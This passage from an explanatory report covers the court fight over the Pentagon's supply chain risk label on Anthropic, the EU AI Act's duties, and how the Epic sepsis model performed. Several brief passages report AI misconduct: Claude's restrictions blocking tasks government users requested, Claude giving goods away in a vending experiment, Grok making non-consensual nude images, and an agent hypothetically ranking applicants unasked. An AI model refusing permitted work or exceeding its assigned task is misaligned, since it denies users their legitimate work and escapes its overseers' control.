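In the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that they took "manipulate" to mean only to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean to decline to allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude through training and declines to allow some uses, so under this reading it could pose a supply chain risk even if its intentions were good.

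Katsas and Rao responded to the point about installed models by noting that the Pentagon can't rely forever on AI systems "trapped in amber". It will need new versions, which Anthropic will have shaped. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They left it to the president and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

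Both sides had based their arguments on the unpredictability of AI models, which can justify either a developer's ban on a use or a customer's ban on the developer. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it a "black box". Both saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it did not trust.

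The two rulings can both stand because they apply laws with different definitions. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but held that they did not control its own review under the broader one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while the wider boycott and the order to other agencies remain blocked.

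The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government had not shown it would have acted over the contract term alone, while the D.C. Circuit found that the contract term was the reason. Some of the difference arises because Lin was also judging the social media posts and the boycott, which went far beyond any concern about military systems. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Michael's memo was central to the case for each.

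### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the D.C. Circuit panel, thought her colleagues had misread the law. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because the law lists it alongside sabotage and maliciously adding functions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

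She also considered whichever developer replaces Anthropic. If that developer objects to a use, it will have to give in or risk being labelled a threat to national security. A developer might reasonably fear that label more than the loss of one contract. In Judge Lin's case, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Her point applies to warnings about reliability as much as to moral objections. The majority made motive irrelevant, so a developer that restricts a use because its model keeps failing at it is in the same position as one that objects on principle. Developers could still report failures without restricting anything, and a sensible military customer would want them to. But a developer that has watched the government punish a competitor may decide to report less, and the Pentagon would then lose evidence of failures,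 which developers are best placed to supply.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

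### Letting Congress set the limits

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Congress could decide this by passing a law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it used. Because members of Congress are elected, this would also answer the government's objection to rule by private companies.

Legislation would also limit what the Pentagon could do under the clause it insisted on, which permits any lawful use. If Congress made a use unlawful, the clause would no longer permit it. For example, if Congress prohibited agencies from using AI to combine purchased data into profiles of Americans who are not under investigation, the prohibition would apply immediately to every model the Pentagon had bought on those terms. No developer would have to risk its business by asking for the restriction.

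The clause on bulk collection that Anthropic proposed and the Pentagon rejected could be a starting point for such a law. The Internet Governance Project goes further, proposing legal frameworks that reward companies for keeping meaningful safety standards, protect them from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands, and deter them from abandoning their principles under government pressure. It would still leave much of the detailed rule-making to companies because they know their systems best. That makes sense for reliability, but it would return decisions about surveillance to the companies, whose authority to make them the government disputes.

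A statute is poorly suited to settling whether a particular model is reliable enough for a weapon, because the answer may change with the next release. Congress could instead specify what evidence the military needs before a weapon may fire without a person's approval, and who must gather it. The Pentagon already tests the models it buys, but it also wants to use them, so the law could assign the final tests to evaluators outside the command that wants the weapon. It could also require the developer to give those evaluators its record of the model's failures.

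Congress would also have to check that the Pentagon complied, and its handling of the Anthropic designation is not encouraging. Section 3252 already requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more information. Misuse of Claude would be harder to notice than an omission from a notice, because much of the work is classified and Anthropic can't see it. A ban on surveillance would therefore need an inspector with access to the Pentagon's records of how it uses the model.

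## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union has settled many questions by law that the United States has left to contracts and lawsuits. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, forbids some uses of AI and divides responsibility for others between the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Act exempts military uses, so it would not have resolved the dispute over Claude. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties, rewrote others and added two bans. The amendments are on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation.

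### Providers, deployers and purposes

The Act's first chapter, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. For example, a firm that sells recruiting software is a provider, even if another company trained the model inside it, and the employer that buys the software is a deployer.

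The Act treats models and systems separately. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models inside it are general-purpose models. OpenAI is the provider of both.

Two further definitions determine which uses a provider must consider. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from this purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems. Under the AI Act, a provider may have to consider foreseeability before selling anything, whereas courts in the California cases consider it after someone has come to harm.

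### Bans and high-risk systems

Lawmakers made some of the judgements themselves. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Most of these bans rest on values. For example, an employer that infers its employees' moods from their faces breaks the law even if every inference is correct.

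The Act permits high-risk systems, subject to conditions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the courts, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Hiring falls within one of the eight areas. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by describing its ranking of applicants as preparation for a human decision.

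Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluates them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It removes what it can by design, reduces what it can't remove, and informs deployers about the rest, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For example, a recruiter might foreseeably misuse recruiting software by phoning the top 20 applicants and never looking at the other 380. The vendor should test how often good candidates rank below the top 20, and might change the screen so that recruiters see some of the lower-ranked applicants.

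Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state the intended purpose, the system's accuracy, and the circumstances in which use or foreseeable misuse could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. Most of the model cards described earlier contained much less. A provider that omits the required information can be fined.

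The deployer's duties, in Article 26, begin with following those instructions. An employer must also:

- give the job of overseeing the system to trained people with the authority to overrule it
- check that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
- watch how the system performs, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears dangerous
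- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and what the deployer will do about it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that ranks applicants must therefore do this assessment, but a private warehouse company does not have to.

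The Omnibus removed one obstacle for deployers that want to look for bias. EU law generally restricts the processing of sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity and health, which makes it hard to check whether software treats groups differently. The new Article 4a exceptionally allows deployers to process this data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards, but it doesn't require them to check for bias.

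### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to the firms that build on it. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and must include the model's intended tasks and usage policy. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are mostly exempt from this duty, unless the model is in the most powerful class.

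Article 55 adds duties for that class concerning systemic risks, dangers that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on it. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues object that regulators like such measures because they are easy to define, although they are often poor proxies for harm. Still, a developer can use the presumption before release to judge whether to expect the extra duties.

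A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model against that limit, reports the results to the EU's AI Office, and normally brings in outside evaluators. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code demands extensive precautions against malicious misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act itself. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. Unfair hiring is not among the four dangers, so the rules on high-risk systems have to provide the main protection for job applicants.

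### What applies now

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
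| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas, including hiring (Articles 9, 13, 25, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and several countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work, said the aim was legal certainty "while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

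Even after the postponement ends on 2 December 2027, a vendor that sold at least one copy of its recruiting software before that date can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Most vendors update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it rewards those that leave an old design unchanged.

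### Who checks a high-risk system

A vendor of hiring software assesses its own product. It compiles the technical documents, declares that the software meets the requirements and registers it in an EU database. Vendors of most other systems in the eight areas do the same.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, are the exception. Their providers need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, unless they have fully applied official standards. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. Many medical devices already need a notified body, which will examine the AI as part of the device. If a product's rules let the manufacturer assess itself by following standards, it can still do so after adding AI, but the standards it follows must also cover the AI requirements.

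The Omnibus lists the types of AI for which an organisation can become a notified body. The list covers 11 groups of products and three kinds of biometric system, but not hiring, lending or education. An employer can still pay an auditor to examine its recruiting software, but the Act neither requires this nor gives the auditor any official standing.

### A chatbot and 400 applicants

Suppose that in 2028 an employer has 400 applicants for a warehouse job. It pastes their résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, although the chatbot's terms forbid any use in hiring. The duties fall as follows:

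1. **The model's developer** must document the model for firms that build on it and, if the model is powerful enough, assess systemic risks. Neither duty requires it to test how well the model ranks applicants.
2. **The chatbot's provider**, often the same company, has not presented the chatbot as a hiring tool, so the chatbot is not a high-risk system. Article 9 therefore doesn't oblige the company to study its use in hiring, however predictable that use may be.
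3. **The employer** has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, test the accuracy, write the technical documents, build in human oversight, and assess and register the system before using it.
4. **The chatbot's original provider** stops being the provider of that specific system. It would normally have to help the employer by handing over documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Because it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it owes the employer none of this.
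5. **The employer** is also still the deployer, so it must oversee and monitor the ranking, keep records and tell the applicants.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that a job applicant may complain to a national authority and ask the employer to explain the software's part in the decision, but a usage policy gives the applicant neither right.

The employer could hardly carry out its duties as provider, because it would have to document a system whose training it knows nothing about, without help from the company that does know. In practice, Article 25 turns the chatbot company's contractual ban into something close to a legal one. An employer that ignores the ban today risks losing its account, but from December 2027 it could also face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the violation,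 and the employer is in the best position to see it.

It is less clear when a deployer has changed a system's purpose. An employer surely has if it writes standing instructions for a chatbot and uses them to rank every applicant. A recruiter who pastes in ten résumés one afternoon may only have misused the chatbot. The Act requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which will need to distinguish a change of purpose from misuse.

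The exemption in step 4 applies less clearly to real usage policies than to the invented one. Anthropic's policy allows hiring uses with human review and notice to applicants. A company that sets such conditions has not clearly excluded the use, so it may have to cooperate with an employer that builds a hiring system on its product. Someone might also argue that hiring is part of the product's stated purpose. A flat ban on hiring uses would avoid both problems, but the conditions probably help applicants more than a ban that nobody enforces.

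Another paragraph of Article 25 could narrow the exemption. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system or model for it, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. It has no exception for suppliers that ruled out the use. An employer could cite it against the chatbot company, but the company would reply that it never agreed to supply a hiring system.

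### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that also separates developers from deployers. As passed, it required both to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, including hiring. Developers had to give deployers documentation about a system's foreseeable uses and known risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell people about its use, and let them appeal against a bad outcome. Small employers were exempt from some of these duties.

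Colorado's version depended more on what the system did in practice. A system was high-risk if it made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in one. An employer using a chatbot to rank applicants would have owed a deployer's duties without anyone having to decide whether the employer had become a provider. The law was otherwise narrower, covering discrimination but not safety in general. In 2025, under pressure to weaken the law, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an alternative design than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do today.

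### A ban added after the Grok scandal

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the Act. In late December, Grok gained a picture-editing feature and the scandal over its sexualised images began. European authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under existing laws on online platforms and data protection, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

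At first, politicians disagreed about whether the AI Act already covered such tools. Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026) reported that 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in January to confirm that it did. McNamara later told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived "a lacuna in the law" and saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill it. On 18 March, two parliamentary committees approved a ban by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text on 7 May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) directly linked the agreement to the outrage over Grok.

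The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal began. Legislatures rarely act this quickly, but the EU could because Parliament was already considering a bill to amend the Act.

The new rules cover realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, and child sexual abuse material. They set different tests for providers and deployers.

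A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material, or if it can predictably and repeatedly do so without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Grok case seems to meet the second condition, because xAI didn't sell Grok as a tool for undressing people, but users could make it do so by typing a request. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and restricting use. The safeguards have to work reliably, so a sentence in the terms of use would not be enough.

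A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for shampoo advertisements does not violate the ban, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. The agency did not help design the safeguards and may not know they are weak.

The definition of a deployer leaves a large gap because it excludes people acting in a personal capacity. The Act's ban on use therefore does not apply to a teenager who uses an AI tool to undress a classmate in a photo for his own amusement. Criminal law may apply to him, and the Omnibus expressly leaves such prosecutions open. In cases like his, the AI Act has to rely on the duties it places on the companies that supply the tools.

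The ban has so far had little effect on nudification websites. Two researchers, Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis, tested the ten most popular ones with an AI-generated picture of a woman. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, nine were accessible from at least two EU countries. Eight of the ten removed clothing and six fully undressed the image without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box for users to tick confirming that they had consent. The results appeared within two days of the ban taking effect, so they show that the websites had not prepared for it, but not whether authorities can enforce it.

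The authorities can act more easily against a company like xAI than against small websites. The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for systems built into very large online platforms, which include X. National authorities are responsible for small websites and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. But an anonymous operator outside the EU may not pay. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or had links to sexual deepfakes online, and that small, often offshore websites host most such material. They want legal duties for the app stores, payment companies and hosting firms that these websites depend on.

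The Commission has begun by asking Google, Apple and Meta whether nudification apps are available or spreading on their services, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers must already comply with the ban, although the Commission is still taking comments on draft guidelines for it until 8 January 2027.

### Disclaimers, missing information and agents

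Article 25 gives companies a reason to disclaim high-risk uses whether or not they try to prevent them. A chatbot company that writes "not for high-risk use" in its documents avoids the duties of a high-risk provider and the duty to help anyone who becomes one. The company still collects subscription fees from employers that ignore the disclaimer.

The Act limits this somewhat, because advertising and sales statements count towards a system's intended purpose. A company that promotes its chatbot to recruiters can't exclude hiring in the small print. The exemption is also reasonable, because a developer that believes its model is unfit to rank people should be free to say so, and it would be odd to make it help customers do what it had told them not to do.

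Lawmakers could be stricter by making a provider guard against foreseeable misuse even if its terms forbid it, as the nudification ban does. This works for nudification because the provider can often recognise the forbidden request or image. It would work less well for hiring, where whether a ranking is lawful depends on testing and oversight that the chatbot company can't see. Lawmakers could still require a company to act if it knows its disclaimer is widely ignored, such as by warning users who upload many résumés.

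Deployers may also lack the information they need to carry out their duties because, as Reed and colleagues warned, developers and vendors may not pass on what they know. The Omnibus helps a company that becomes a provider by making its right to learn about known failures explicit. An ordinary deployer still depends on its provider's instructions and can't easily tell what they omit. An employer could get some of the missing information by demanding test results before it buys, though a small employer has little bargaining power.

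Roles can also be hard to assign. One company may train a model, build the chatbot and use it to hire its own staff. A consultant who writes an employer's ranking instructions may not know whether he is a provider. Reed and colleagues think it important to identify the firms between the developer and the final user, because these firms adapt the AI to a more specific task. The Act has no separate role for them. Article 25 partly resolves this by assigning the role of provider according to what a company does rather than what it calls itself.

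AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to divide duties this way. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and distinct people responsible for it. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version did much better there, but the improvement did not carry over to the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

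An agent could also take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill next week's interview slots, and it ranks the 400 applicants to choose whom to invite. The provider did not intend the ranking and the employer did not ask for it, so it is hard to say who changed the system's purpose. The employer chose the goal and gave the agent access to the applications, which is a fair reason to hold the employer responsible. But the employer can carry out a deployer's duties only if it knows that the ranking took place. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in their actions, and an employer that checks its agent's work once a month would have the same problem.

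## A hospital sepsis alarm that failed outside its developer's tests

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to monitor how a system performs when they use it. Some American hospitals have done this with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that performed much worse on their patients than in its developer's tests. Their results are some of the best evidence for letting deployers judge where a model must not be used, though few deployers are as well equipped as these hospitals.

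Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US government's heart and lung institute, reports that sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year. Its common symptoms, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in other illnesses. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to find cases before they become obvious.

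Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software. Every 15 minutes, the model combines facts about a patient, each with a fixed weight, into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it.

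Epic and its critics disagreed even about what counted as sepsis, although the sepsis model has only one task and so should have been easier to test than a general-purpose model.

### The test in Michigan

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, already had a licence for the model when Karandeep Singh, a professor there, became chair of its machine learning committee. He grew curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools' performance. He and his colleagues tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021 and described it as the first independent test of the model.

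The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* explains that Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers got 0.63.

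Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, it sounded in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off the alarm, here 22 out of 66, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 22 out of 181, or 12%. A nurse would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The study also found that 95% of the stays without an alarm were free of sepsis, but this offers little reassurance because 93% of all stays were.

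Even some of the 22 correct alarms were of little use, because doctors had often started treatment in time without them. The alarm caught 183 patients who did not get antibiotics promptly, or about five per 1,000 stays, so staff would have had to deal with 181 alarms to reach five patients whose treatment was late. Of the 44 patients the alarm missed, about 27 got prompt antibiotics anyway. Neither the alarm nor the doctors caught the remaining 18 or so in time.

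### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals differ in how they bill. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

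Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and it used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, the alarm sounds at a quarter past, and the patient meets the formal definition at five. The alarm would count as nearly three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it sounded.

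In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic medical centre, leaving out more of the late scores each time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
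| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors had also ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. About 5% of all patients had sepsis, so an alarm at that stage gave doctors almost no information. Some of the decline may simply reflect how little a patient's record contains early in the stay, but that is also when doctors most need a warning.

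The model's accuracy also depends on the patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. In two county emergency departments, the model caught only 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests.

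The effect of different patients was the only problem that clearly required a deployer to discover it. Epic, or an outside auditor with access to Epic's existing records, could have found the problems with billing codes and late alarms, but a deployer was the one that checked.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, which it said hospitals should do before using it. It also said that Michigan's alarm threshold was low. A low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms and suit doctors and nurses on the ward. This is a fair point about the 159 false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself had recommended, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

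Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. That access helps a hospital that knows what to look for, but not outsiders who want to check the figures on everyone's behalf.

The company's better argument was that patients had benefited, and it cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes another study, in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. The findings can all be true, because an alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight may still help if a hospital has staff ready to respond to it, and may do harm if overworked nurses learn to ignore it.

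A hospital deciding whether to switch the model off needs to compare it with whatever would replace it, which may also be a poor alarm. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that, by the company's own analysis, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common scoring method and was more sensitive.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had each retrained it first. To compare the four systems, they set each alarm to catch 60% of the cases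 the model could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alarms | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. This time Epic's figures were a reasonable guide to overall accuracy, but a hospital could not have used them to decide where to set the alarm. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

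Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Doctors may recognise many of the others on arrival, but a hospital would be wrong to expect the alarm to cover everyone.

False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the number of alarms but does not make any single alarm more accurate.

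Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some may have had good reason to keep the original, because its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But Michigan itself, which had found the original's failures, still relied on it to trigger alerts until it switched in November 2024. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently for comparison because the hospitals needed the alarms for patient care.

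Testing an alarm while it is in use can make it look more accurate than it is. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and this study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. Some patients may therefore have been counted as having sepsis partly because the alarm went off. Sepsis rates didn't rise when the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect less likely.

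Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, avoided this problem by testing the model before anyone relied on it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the steps:

1. They trained the new version on about 250,000 of the system's past visits.
2. They ran it for nearly six months in 2024 on 198,494 new visits, storing the scores without showing them to doctors.
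3. They compared the scores with what happened to the patients, using three common definitions of sepsis.

The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in training, 0.94 under the one used for federal quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A vendor or hospital could therefore make the same alarm look better or worse by choosing a definition, without misreporting anything.

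The choice of patients matters just as much. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department to a ward, the AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second figure would have been more useful to a hospital that planned to use the alarm on its wards.

### Which hospitals can test their own alarms

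Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite 2025 research by Nong and colleagues on how American hospitals evaluate predictive models. A hospital can test a tool without knowing how the model works, because it only has to compare scores with outcomes. But someone has to extract the records, choose a definition of sepsis, work out when each case began and interpret the results.

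The hospitals that have published tests had such people. Most were university hospitals, but MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay, and the study of the two county emergency departments came partly from a public health system in Houston. Both organizations have their own health data departments. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate models, just as they employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. It also warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible, and that developers would then have to publish more or share code and data.

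Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure an alarm's sensitivity precisely. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly rural hospitals, had 102 cases between them during the silent test. Suppose one of them had tested the alarm alone on 50 cases and it had caught 30. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Under the definition used for quality reporting, the two hospitals had only 19 cases combined. The employer with 400 applicants has the same difficulty and can't distinguish a small bias from chance.

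Small hospitals could pool their records or rely on tests from similar hospitals. A regional body or an outside auditor could run one test for 20 of them. The result would be less specific to each hospital but much more precise, and no hospital would need its own data scientist. Each hospital would still have to decide how many false alarms its nurses can handle, because that depends on how many nurses are on duty.

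Epic in particular also needs outside oversight. Singh praised the company for letting others run their own models inside its record software, but he argued that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because the company both controls this marketplace and competes in it.

### The rule on out-of-scope uses

Until recently, federal policy was to give hospitals more of the information they need to judge such tools. The HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, covered federally certified health record software, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

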